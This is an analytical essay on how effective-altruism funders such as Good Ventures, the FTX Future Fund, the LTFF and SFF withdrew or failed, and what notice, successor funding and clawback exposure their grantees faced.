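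The organisations known to have received exit grants may also be unusual. A funder is probably more likely to make an exit grant to a group that it likes, that it feels responsible for, or that could complain loudly. If so, the five known cases are a poor guide to how Open Philanthropy treated other grantees, and probably make it look more generous than it was.

Searching for the missing exits by listing every organisation whose last grant has run out would turn up many that Open Philanthropy did not drop. Some grants were never likely to be renewed, such as the $20,000 it gave for prizes at an AI safety hackathon. Other grantees will have closed, found different funders or decided not to reapply. A grantee may also receive money through more than one organisation. InterACT, a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, received $775,000 through the university and $59,400 through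 a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. If the university's grant lapsed and the charity's continued, a search by organisation would wrongly count the laboratory as dropped. Manifund also notes that some of Coefficient's AI safety grants are not public, so an organisation that seems to have lost its funding may still have it.

Even a confirmed refusal has become harder to interpret. One commenter in *lukeprog's Quick takes* pointed out that Good Ventures used to approve practically everything that Open Philanthropy recommended. When Open Philanthropy turned a project down, people could assume that most of its staff had a low opinion of the project. That assumption stopped being safe once Good Ventures ruled out whole kinds of work, as the endorsement of Non-Trivial shows.

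A researcher could get a better count by asking every organisation that received an AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy in, say, 2022 or 2023 whether the support had ended, when it found out and what final funding it got. The timing is especially important, because an award date is a poor guide to how much notice a grantee had. Non-Trivial's exit grant dates from April 2025, but by then the organisation had already spent weeks looking for a funder to replace Good Ventures.

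## Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from several sub-causes

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work. Non-Trivial and Lightcone lost support as a result, as did charities working on shrimp, insects and wild animals. Several of the animal charities published when their funding would end and which funders had replaced it, so their cases show more about how the withdrawal worked than most of the AI cases do.

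### What Good Ventures announced

Good Ventures announced the withdrawal in a three-paragraph statement, *An update from Good Ventures*. It would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. A sub-cause is part of a larger programme, as shrimp welfare is part of farm animal welfare. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any focus area. It had already told the immediately affected grantees, and it apologised to them. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of their work and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

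Good Ventures gave very roughly $570 million through Open Philanthropy in 2024, so the 5 percent it was leaving was worth up to $28 million a year. This estimate is based on 2025, when Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than 50 percent, to over $1 billion, and more than doubled the part that came from other donors, to over $200 million. The percentage is a poor guide to what any one grantee lost. Open Philanthropy gave $2 million a year to Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and carries out research on the welfare of wild animals. That was about a third of 1 percent of the $570 million, but about half of Wild Animal Initiative's budget.

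Alexander Berger shared the statement on the EA Forum and apologised to grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better. He also said it was a structural risk that so many groups relied on one funder, especially in work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety. He gave one example of what Good Ventures would not fund: research on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this as a new focus area.

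Neither Berger nor Good Ventures published a list of the sub-causes. Commenters and grantees pieced much of it together, naming wild animals, all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), some gene editing, and outreach to high-school students. Lightcone's case added projects close to the LessWrong community to the list.

Good Ventures' policy had also affected two other areas related to AI, but this became clear only when it relaxed the policy in October 2025. The areas were right-of-centre AI policy and macrostrategy, which is research on the large-scale questions that could shape humanity's long-term future. Berger wrote at the time that Good Ventures would consider "a wider range" of recommendations on right-of-centre AI policy. This partly supports Oliver Habryka's complaint that Open Philanthropy had been avoiding conservative groups, though the phrase also implies that some such grants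 had been possible all along.

### Why Moskovitz wanted to fund fewer things

Good Ventures' official reason was that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", with each new cause and sub-cause taking its leaders' time and energy. One commenter found this hard to believe, since Good Ventures was dropping research on digital minds, a tiny area, while keeping technical AI safety, a large one.

Dustin Moskovitz replied to many of the comments. He said that he found an area more draining when he lacked conviction about it. He had thought for a long time about whether to fund insect welfare instead of more work on chickens, cows or pigs, and had not yet been persuaded. Insect welfare did not cost much, but Open Philanthropy kept adding small areas like this, and he engaged with nearly all of them to some degree. He would rather see someone who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel".

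Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money supported, even indirectly. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not even voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him for Boudin's rise. A public clarification helped only a little. Moskovitz had once suggested giving a large endowment to an independent grantmaker so that the unusual grants would no longer be his decisions, but his team told him critics would still hold him responsible.

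Many commenters attributed the withdrawal to worries about public relations, but Moskovitz said repeatedly that avoiding bad press was only part of the aim. He said that his capacity for stress, his attention and his political influence were more limited than his money. He also did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. One commenter pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures was going to keep funding. That is a fair objection to withdrawing to avoid bad press, but it does not address his other reasons.

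His third reason was that he wanted the field to have more donors. He thought effective altruism had become less appealing to other funders as Open Philanthropy expanded, and that the two were connected. One commenter doubted that the movement could have both more funders and a better reputation, because a single dominant funder can at least refuse to pay for reckless projects. FTX had quickly funded several that looked bad. Moskovitz replied only that spreading risky work across funders sometimes reduces some of the risks.

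Habryka thought the policy would discourage donors, because he believed unusual research had drawn Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb to the field. McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, later paid for some of the work that Good Ventures dropped. This fits Habryka's view of what interests McCaleb, and also Moskovitz's hope that somebody else would pay.

The critics mostly objected to how Moskovitz was leaving. Few claimed that he had to keep funding work he did not believe in. His reasons for leaving have different implications for how he should have done it. If he was short of attention, Good Ventures could have given every grantee another two years of unrestricted money, which takes very little attention to administer. It could afford to, since it was planning to increase its giving overall. It has since greatly increased its giving in other areas. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion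 in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to global health work recommended by GiveWell.

If his concern was responsibility, funding the work for two more years would have kept him responsible for that long. A short exit would then make more sense, though it is harder on the grantees. Either way, he had reason to help other donors find the work he was leaving.

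### The missing list

A small donor asked Berger for a list of the sub-causes, because areas that had just lost their largest funder might now be the best places to give. Founders deciding what kind of organisation to start would have found it useful too. A few months later, another EA Forum user was still trying to collect the information from grantees, in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

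In reply to the general complaint, Berger said Open Philanthropy was open to working on the dropped areas with other funders. His post had twice invited such funders to get in touch, and his staff planned to do much more to find them. But as one commenter pointed out, digital minds was the only area the post named, so a donor who cared about shrimp would not have known to get in touch.

Private contacts may have worked better for large donors. The Navigation Fund offered to replace the funding of every recurring grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme could no longer support. Open Philanthropy or the grantees had probably told the fund who was affected, since it could hardly have made the offer otherwise. A donor with $5,000 had to read through forum comments instead.

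Moskovitz said he was giving few details because people in effective altruism would use each one to start another argument: "give an inch, fight a mile". The long discussion under Berger's post gives his claim some support. Grantees may also have wanted privacy. According to a comment on *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (Meyer Shorb, 2024), the Navigation Fund published no list of the charities it was rescuing because at least one feared bad publicity.

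A list of subjects would have avoided that problem, because it need not name any grantees. Moskovitz would have faced more arguments about where he had drawn the lines, but he faced many anyway. The lack of a list may also have affected grantees that kept their funding, since a group that does not know which subjects are off limits has reason to avoid anything close to them. Habryka warned that people would avoid subjects they thought might put Good Ventures off. Moskovitz accepted his word that this was happening and said he would try to reduce it.

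It is less clear how freely Open Philanthropy's staff could help grantees look for new money. One anonymous commenter had heard from former grantees that staff could do less than Berger suggested. At least some grantees did get encouragement. Wild Animal Initiative said several sources had assured it that Open Philanthropy still considered its work effective.

### How much notice a simultaneous exit needs

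Another commenter compared the withdrawal to a mass layoff. In the United States, people expect an employer to give more warning when it dismisses many workers at once, because they will all be looking for similar jobs in the same place. Grantees that lose the same funder at once have the same problem. The commenter added that Good Ventures was leaving for reasons mostly unrelated to the grantees' work, and that its earlier grants had helped put them in this position.

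The grantees whose dates are public had a good deal of warning:

| Grantee | Open Philanthropy's share of budget | End of its money | Notice from June 2024 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90% | End of 2025 | 18 months | Navigation Fund through 2026 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | About half | June 2026 | 24 months | Navigation Fund, about $1M for the rest of 2026 |
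| Wild Animal Welfare Program at New York University | Unknown | August 2025 | 14 months | Navigation Fund, about $200,000 a year for 18 months |
| Rethink Priorities (animal research) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Navigation Fund for insects through 2026, nothing secure for the rest |
| Insect welfare scientists | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Arthropoda Foundation, in part |

The three known notice periods are all longer than the year most guides recommend, and Wild Animal Initiative's matches the two years Norris prefers. But the length of notice seems to have depended on when each grantee last received a grant. Wild Animal Initiative was one year into a three-year, $6 million grant, and Open Philanthropy confirmed that it would pay the rest. If the same grant had started two years earlier, it would have ended in the month of the announcement. Neither Good Ventures nor Berger promised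 a minimum period, and when the commenter who made the layoff comparison asked about the timetable, nobody in the discussion gave one.

To apply the commenter's principle, a funder leaving a whole area could guarantee every recurring grantee at least 18 months of funding from the announcement, topping up the grants that would end sooner. A grantee with six months left, for example, would get another year. For work funded at $28 million a year, top-ups averaging six months across all grants would cost $14 million. That is about 2.5 percent of what Good Ventures gave through Open Philanthropy in 2024, on the same rough estimate.

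### The Navigation Fund as successor

The Navigation Fund was in its first full year when it made its offer, and wild animals had not been one of its priorities. It made a non-binding commitment to support the affected grantees through 2026. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, was delighted but worried that people would take the news to mean "everything is fine now".

For Wild Animal Initiative, the grant replaced Open Philanthropy's funding for the second half of 2026, about $1 million. Meyer Shorb calculated that this would keep the organisation going for another three months at its current spending of about $4 million a year, or five months if it cut its budget by 40 percent. At the time, he thought the cut was more likely. Most of it would have come from grants to university researchers, which he expected to shrink by 50 to 80 percent.

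The organisation seems to have avoided a cut of that size. According to *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026*, its 2025 budget was $3.77 million. For 2026 it wanted $4.1 million and two more staff, and by November 2025 it had only $267,000 left to raise. It had also won its first grants from foundations outside effective altruism, and one of the planned hires would look for more. It expected this person to raise about half of their salary in the first year and at least four times as much in the second.

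Long notice probably helped, since the organisation could test how much it could raise before deciding what to cut. But its 2026 income still included six months of funding each from Open Philanthropy and the Navigation Fund. In 2027 it will have no funding from Open Philanthropy and may have none from the Navigation Fund.

Shrimp Welfare Project, which buys producers electrical stunners to make shrimp unconscious before slaughter, depended far more heavily on Open Philanthropy. The Navigation Fund covers its overheads and a few stunners, so the charity tells other donors that their gifts can go directly to buying more. This has made the charity easier to support, because few donors like to cover overheads.

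The charity could also show them an outside endorsement. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* estimates, with great uncertainty, that the stunners spare about 10,000 animals a worse death per dollar. Other money was available for farmed aquatic animals. According to *Aquatic Animal Funding Recommendations*, a group of major donors funded ten organisations in 2025. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* reports that its animal welfare fund gave $137,000 to Crustacean Compassion, a British charity, and recommended that a partner give $148,000 for shrimp campaigns.

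Research projects did less well. Rethink Priorities kept its insect work but said in the discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Scientists studying whether insects can suffer set up the Arthropoda Foundation to raise money together, but it had replaced only part of the funding they lost. In the same discussion, the director of Leaf, which works with high-school students, said the new policy had left it short of money and no other funder had stepped in.

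Some of the loss was expected growth, which does not appear in any grantee's accounts. Open Philanthropy had been increasing its support for wild animal welfare since 2019, and Meyer Shorb had expected it to fund new projects, such as a field trial of wildlife contraception. The Navigation Fund planned no further grants in that field until at least 2027, so it could preserve the existing organisations but not replace the growth. In *RP is looking for project founders in neglected animal areas*, Rethink Priorities has since advertised for people to start new projects on wild animals and invertebrates, saying that far fewer organisations work on these problems than their scale warrants.

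The Navigation Fund's commitment ends at the end of 2026, and it planned to decide late in the year whether to continue. In 2024, Meyer Shorb thought the fund would probably support Wild Animal Initiative through 2027 but probably not through 2028. Shrimp Welfare Project is more vulnerable because it replaced one dominant funder with another. A successor that commits to one year at a time gives such a grantee more notice, but the grantee still has to look for lasting funding.

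### The partial reopening of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, but only case by case for now. He did not think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy could by then offer promising projects to other donors if Good Ventures did not want them. He did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or high-school students, and a month later Wild Animal Initiative was still telling donors that Open Philanthropy no longer funded its field.

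Other funders had already moved into digital minds. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a joint programme from Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025* describes it as the first large-scale call for funding proposals specifically on AI consciousness and moral status. Longview ran another round in 2026, with a deadline in July. Its *Request for Proposals* offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year. Compared with the year before, the announcement, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, asked for more work on how society should respond to AI systems that might have moral status.

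In 2024, Good Ventures could largely close this area by withdrawing. Two years later the area had several funders, as Moskovitz had said he wanted. The withdrawal may have helped by showing donors a gap, but the new funders might have come even if Good Ventures had stayed, because the subject was becoming more prominent. Anthropic, for example, had hired a researcher to work on the welfare of AI models and had begun to discuss the subject in the reports it publishes with new models.

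A reversal does not undo the damage to groups that acted on the original decision. Suppose a research group had four people working on digital minds and let two of them go in January 2025. It hears in October that Good Ventures is interested again, wins a grant in March 2026 and has two new researchers in place by July. The group has lost 18 months of work from each of two researchers, and the new ones have to learn what their predecessors knew. This is a serious loss in a field where, according to Longview Philanthropy, the main obstacle to progress is the shortage of people working on it.

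A group that had ignored the announcement and spent its reserves to keep all four researchers would have been better off. Grantees in the areas that remain closed may notice this and delay necessary cuts, hoping for another reversal. A funder can discourage this by saying which areas it is not reconsidering. Berger did not do this in October 2025, though he hoped to share clearer limits on Good Ventures' interests later.

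A funder that reopens an area also has to tell the people who lost out. Berger announced this reopening in a comment under his post from the year before, and linked to it at the top of the post. Twelve days later, another user reposted the comment because some people seemed to have missed it. At the end of the year, The Digital Minds Newsletter still wrote only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work. Berger had promised to tell people in the field once Open Philanthropy had worked out where digital minds belonged in its programmes. An email to every grantee that had lost money under the 2024 policy, with an application deadline, would have reached them faster and more reliably.

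### Handing university groups to Kairos

Open Philanthropy also gave up its programme for university groups, which paid students to run discussion groups and courses, but in this case it had a successor ready. It announced the same day that Kairos, an organisation that helps build the AI safety field, would take over funding most university AI safety groups. Kairos published its own funding programme and plans, so organisers who read the news could immediately find out where to apply.

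Open Philanthropy generally prefers to pass its small-grant programmes to other organisations. It had already handed its funding for effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism, but had kept the AI safety groups because nobody was clearly able to take them on. It now thought Kairos could, because it had a good team and a record of supporting organisers. Open Philanthropy's own staff had not given organisers as much active help as they needed. It said in the announcement that it still considered the organisers' work extremely valuable.

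Open Philanthropy could hand groups over to Kairos easily because it still wanted them to have money. Moskovitz wanted to stop paying for insect welfare altogether, so Open Philanthropy's staff could not have arranged a handover on the same terms, however much they planned. If Good Ventures had given them time, they could still have looked for a successor before the announcement and named it on the day, as they did with Kairos.

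One weakness of the handover was that it took effect immediately, so a student about to apply to Open Philanthropy had to start again with a funder that might have different standards. University groups are much simpler to hand over than the Gates Foundation's HIV programmes in India, but their organisers are students who plan by the term and often leave after a year or two. Open Philanthropy could have accepted applications for one more term while Kairos got started.

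The announcement also left open who would fund Kairos's grants. If most of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, the groups have gained a more attentive grantmaker but not a second source of funds. If Good Ventures then left university outreach, the decision would still affect the groups through Kairos, which would be looking for a new funder at the same time as they were.

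## When a funder fails or lets grants lapse: the FTX Future Fund and short-term grants

Unlike Open Philanthropy, which could choose when to hand its university groups to Kairos, the staff of the FTX Future Fund could not choose when to stop funding their grantees. Their money came from a company that failed within days.

### The collapse of the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, an exchange where customers traded and stored cryptocurrency. His foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022. According to Fortune (2022), the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), which repeats the fund's own figures, reports that by 1 September its staff had committed over $160 million in grants and investments. More than 100 outsiders, called regrantors,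 had committed over $50 million more from budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The fund typically approved their choices within 72 hours.

By the middle of 2022, the fund had committed about $132 million, of which roughly $20 million (15 percent) was for AI. If that share held until September, the fund had by then promised AI projects about $32 million. Regrantors had chosen 60 of the 76 AI grants. Most regrants across all subjects were for less than $50,000, so many recipients were probably individuals or small projects without savings.

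FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw deposits that it no longer had. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report, some researchers at top universities never received the money they had been promised, and others were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

It is unclear how much of the $210 million the fund had paid. According to one 2022 press report, $90 million had gone through the fund, which would leave up to $120 million unpaid, but that figure may be out of date or include money that was only promised. Grantees due to be paid in instalments were especially at risk. The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from a related foundation, Building a Stronger Future, and expected payments in April 2023 and April 2024. Fortune reported that the foundation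 put both on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would pay for the work from other sources, which a researcher living on a stipend could not have done.

### How clawback works

The managers of a bankrupt company's estate collect what the company still owns and distribute it to the people it owes. They can also try to recover some payments the company made before it failed, which is known as clawback. Grants are vulnerable to clawback because the company got nothing of financial value in return and made them at a time when it could not pay its debts. The grantee may have to repay the money even if it knew nothing about any fraud.

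In an ordinary exit, a grantee loses only future income. When a funder goes bankrupt, its estate may also demand back money the grantee has already spent. Suppose a research group receives $500,000 in March, hires three people and has spent $400,000 by November. The estate then demands the full amount. The group has to replace the $400,000 it spent and pay legal fees. It uses money that other donors gave for future research, which now goes to the creditors of a company those donors had nothing to do with. Without the grant, the group would have done less research, but it would not be in debt.

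Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the largest known repayment in this part of the charity world. Longterm Wiki reports that it settled for $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX. A law firm's investigation found no evidence that Effective Ventures' leaders had known about the fraud. A commenter replying to Habryka in *Habryka's quick takes* thought that Effective Ventures probably had no workable defence against claims for the money it received in 2022, and had settled in return for the estate dropping claims about 2018 and 2019.

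The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money in a settlement. Lightcone had spent almost all of its grant before the collapse. It says that it offered the estate a large fraction of its assets and cash, and that the estate refused, made no counteroffer, and then sued. Lightcone later settled with the help of Jaan Tallinn's advance.

Most recipients never faced a lawsuit. *FTX Examiner Report*, a 2024 post by Molly from Open Philanthropy's legal team, summarises what a court-appointed examiner found. The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, and had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. But many people with grants under $50,000 had already received letters demanding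 repayment, and they did not know which grants the lawyers would consider too small to pursue.

That uncertainty lasted two years. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the deadline for new claims against grantees passed in November 2024. Grantees should now be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A careful grantee might have left its whole grant unspent for those two years.

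In the end, the creditors hardly needed the charities' money. According to Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024), the vast majority of customers were likely to receive about 118 percent of their claims. The estate valued those claims at November 2022 prices, so customers still missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. Nobody could have counted on this recovery when the estate began asking for money back. A charity that settled had probably given up any right to share in it.

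### The rescue

Open Philanthropy, the obvious alternative funder, was also cutting back. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it announced a pause on most new grants for reducing long-term risks, a category that included AI safety. It promised to honour its existing commitments and to prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees' work.

Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism community building. It accepted them from grantees who had never received their money and from those who had received it but wanted to set it aside in case they had to return it. The form was short, and applicants could attach whatever they had sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner in urgent cases, but warned that some decisions might take longer.

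The offer did not guarantee any money. Open Philanthropy judged applications by its usual standard, which it expected to become stricter, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It did promise to consider the benefits of stability. A project that a regrantor had liked could therefore lose its funding for good if Open Philanthropy did not like it too.

Open Philanthropy also declined to promise to cover clawbacks. One commenter thought such a guarantee might be cheap and would spare grantees a lot of stress. Another replied that it could attract lawsuits. A lawyer has little reason to sue a graduate student with no savings unless a large foundation has agreed to pay the student's debt. The second argument seems stronger, particularly since the estate decided not to pursue the smallest grants.

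Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published how many people applied or how much it paid in total. Five months after the announcement, a commenter asked under the post whether the programme had made any grants, and got no public answer. But Open Philanthropy does list $753,162 in grants that helped individuals plan a change of career. It lists grants to organisations on other pages, mixed in with its ordinary grants, so the total for the rescue is hard to work out.

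The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could act faster because it already made "speculation grants", small rapid grants between its main rounds. Tallinn doubled the budgets for these grants. But commenters on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* pointed out that only charities and projects hosted by charities could receive them, which excluded most individuals. One commenter also understood that the extra money came out of the next main round. If so, the increase would have helped a group that could not pay its staff in December but left less money for applicants the following year. Nonlinear, a small organisation in the field, also advertised emergency funding.

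Open Philanthropy offered to forward applications, with the applicants' permission, to anyone willing to give at least a six-figure sum. Donors therefore did not have to find the stranded grantees themselves.

The surviving funders had staff to read applications, money to cover urgent salaries and relationships with other donors. But they could not replace a funder that had promised $210 million in about six months, because most of their own money was already committed or intended for something else. The Future Fund's former staff could have told other funders why they had chosen each grantee, if their lawyers allowed it. This would have helped most with grantees chosen by regrantors, who often knew things about the applicants that did not appear on a form.

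### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortage in 2023

Many people who lost FTX money turned to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the few places where an individual could apply at any time. It was losing income too. Open Philanthropy had provided 40 percent of its funding in 2022 but then stopped making fixed grants to it, partly because both sides wanted more independence from each other. For six months it would instead give two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Linch (2023), one of the LTFF's managers, set out the resulting gap in a public appeal:

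| Six months from late summer 2023 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants the LTFF wanted to make | $6.0M |
| Its share of running costs | $0.2M |
| Expected donations | $0.7M |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4M |
| Shortfall | $4.1M |

The match made the fund's income less stable, because the LTFF lost three dollars for each dollar a donor did not give. It also gave donors a strong reason to give. By 13 September they had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million with the match, and Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for that period. Caleb wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* that the match ran out in December. That implies a total of about $5.25 million, nearly $1 million short of the target.

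During the shortage, one fund manager read a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of them, but the LTFF was on course to fund far fewer. Many of the applications came from people who had just finished MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and wanted to continue the research they had started there. They needed an answer quickly, before they had to take another job.

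The LTFF had raised its standard for grants twice since November 2022, the second time because it was worried about running out of cash. A researcher could therefore do everything promised in the first year and still be refused funding for a second, even if the project would have qualified a year earlier. Applicants could learn from the public appeal that money was tight, but not whether they themselves should start looking for a job.

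### What LTFF applicants heard in 2026

When the LTFF closed in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's remit, and gave about $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds promised to answer every existing applicant, and to tell applicants directly if it passed their applications to the new fund. With applicants' permission, it also sent their applications to Lightcone Commons, so they did not have to apply again.

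These arrangements help people who had already applied. But someone halfway through a one-year grant who had planned to ask for a renewal that winter has to approach a new funder. According to its page on the EA Funds site, the Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from individuals at any time but concentrates on new projects, so a researcher who wants a third year for the same work may not fit.

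The new fund also starts small. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made over 820 grants in its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each. The new fund's seed money would pay for only about 20 grants of that size. The fund is trying to raise much more, but the LTFF's endorsements don't carry over to it. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot rely on its evaluation of the LTFF when deciding whether to recommend a new fund with a different team. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so small donors have lost two familiar options at about the same time.

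The new team will also have to speed up decisions. In an update before the closure, EA Funds admitted that some applicants had "waited too long for decisions". A slow decision leaves someone whose grant is about to end with less time to find other work.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly rounds

SFF publishes its timetable, its funder's priorities and an estimate of how much it will give. It also warns applicants that a recommendation from its panel does not guarantee a grant. This should keep them from mistaking one year's grant for a promise of another. In Le Cornu and colleagues' terms, the exit is embedded in each grant from the start.

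That general warning does little to help a grantee plan for a particular year. Suppose a group receives $300,000 in November to last twelve months, applies again the next summer, and learns in September that the panel has not recommended it. The group has two months of money left, and SFF's next yearly round is a year away. By the definition used for other funders, the group had two months' notice, although SFF never misled it.

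The amount available is also hard to predict. In 2024, SFF estimated that it would distribute $5 million to $15 million, but its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* put the final total at $19.86 million. Recent surprises have favored applicants, but a group can't budget on that basis. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve evaluators across three tracks. The panel can change between rounds, so a group may be refused only because this year's evaluators have different preferences.

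Speculation grants soften this a little. They arrive before the main decision, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally counts them towards the amount the panel recommends. SFF says an applicant needs one to be guaranteed a place in the main round. In 2024, about $0.85 million of these grants exceeded what the panel later recommended. For the applicants who received it, the extra money worked rather like a small tie-off grant, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

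Lightcone Commons should shorten the wait, because an application that misses one of its quarterly rounds can go into the next. A group rejected in October could try again in January, perhaps with different funders taking part. But the funders can withdraw at any time, and Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round only if others provided another $10 million. If later rounds had the same condition and a large funder left, applicants could lose Tallinn's money as well.

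### Bridging grants for individuals

None of these funders seems to routinely offer a final grant to individuals whose support is ending. The closest example is Open Philanthropy's career-transition money after the FTX collapse, which was a response to one emergency. SFF mostly can't fund individuals. Researchers can ask the Transformative AI Fund for a few months' support while they plan their next step, but they compete with people who want to start something new.

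A funder could reasonably decide against automatic bridging grants. A stipend has a clear end date, and a skilled researcher can usually find paid work faster than an organisation can replace a major donor. Suppose a fund supports 100 people for a year at $60,000 each and renews half of them. Paying the other 50 for three more months would cost $750,000, enough to support 12 new people for a year. In 2023, the LTFF would have had to turn away more applicants to pay for this.

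But individuals seldom have colleagues who can raise money while they finish the research, and some have moved country or left a degree for the grant. A funder could help them much more cheaply by deciding on renewals three months before the money runs out than by offering bridging grants. It could reserve those grants for the people who need them most, or for cases where it caused the delay.

### What funders can prepare before a forced exit

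A funder that has failed cannot give a year's notice, make a tie-off grant or reduce its payments gradually. Funders therefore have to take precautions while they still have money, and each precaution has limits.

Paying in advance protects grantees from missed instalments. For example, a company might award a three-year grant of $600,000 and fail after 18 months. A grantee paid $200,000 at the start of each year would never get the last $200,000. A grantee paid in full at the start would have all the money, but the company's bankruptcy estate might be able to claim back $600,000 instead of $400,000. Paying in advance works best when the donor has already moved the money into a separate foundation, well before anyone doubts the donor's finances. Even then, the estate may still be able to pursue the money if the donor was insolvent when it made the transfer.

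Funders can also tell grantees if their money depends on one company or one volatile asset, and how much they have set aside to meet their promises. Future Fund grantees could not have discovered a fraud that had fooled FTX's customers and investors, but grantees who are told about a funding risk can plan for it. They might, for example, wait for the second instalment before hiring a second person. Such warnings matter again now because, as EA Funds notes, the field expects billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. If these donors' wealth is in AI shares, a single crash could force many of them to cut back at once.

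Funders could agree in advance to cover each other's grantees for a few months if one of them fails. They could use a common application form, ask grantees for permission to share their files, and each keep some money in reserve. If every funder on Manifund's list except SFF set aside 5 percent of its expected 2026 giving, the reserves would total about $89 million, more than SFF was expected to give in the whole year. The same arrangement would barely help if Coefficient Giving failed, because the other funders' reserves would total about $43 million, enough to replace Coefficient's $1 billion a year for about 16 days. A funder of that size would have to protect its grantees with its own reserves, held apart from the assets most likely to fail.
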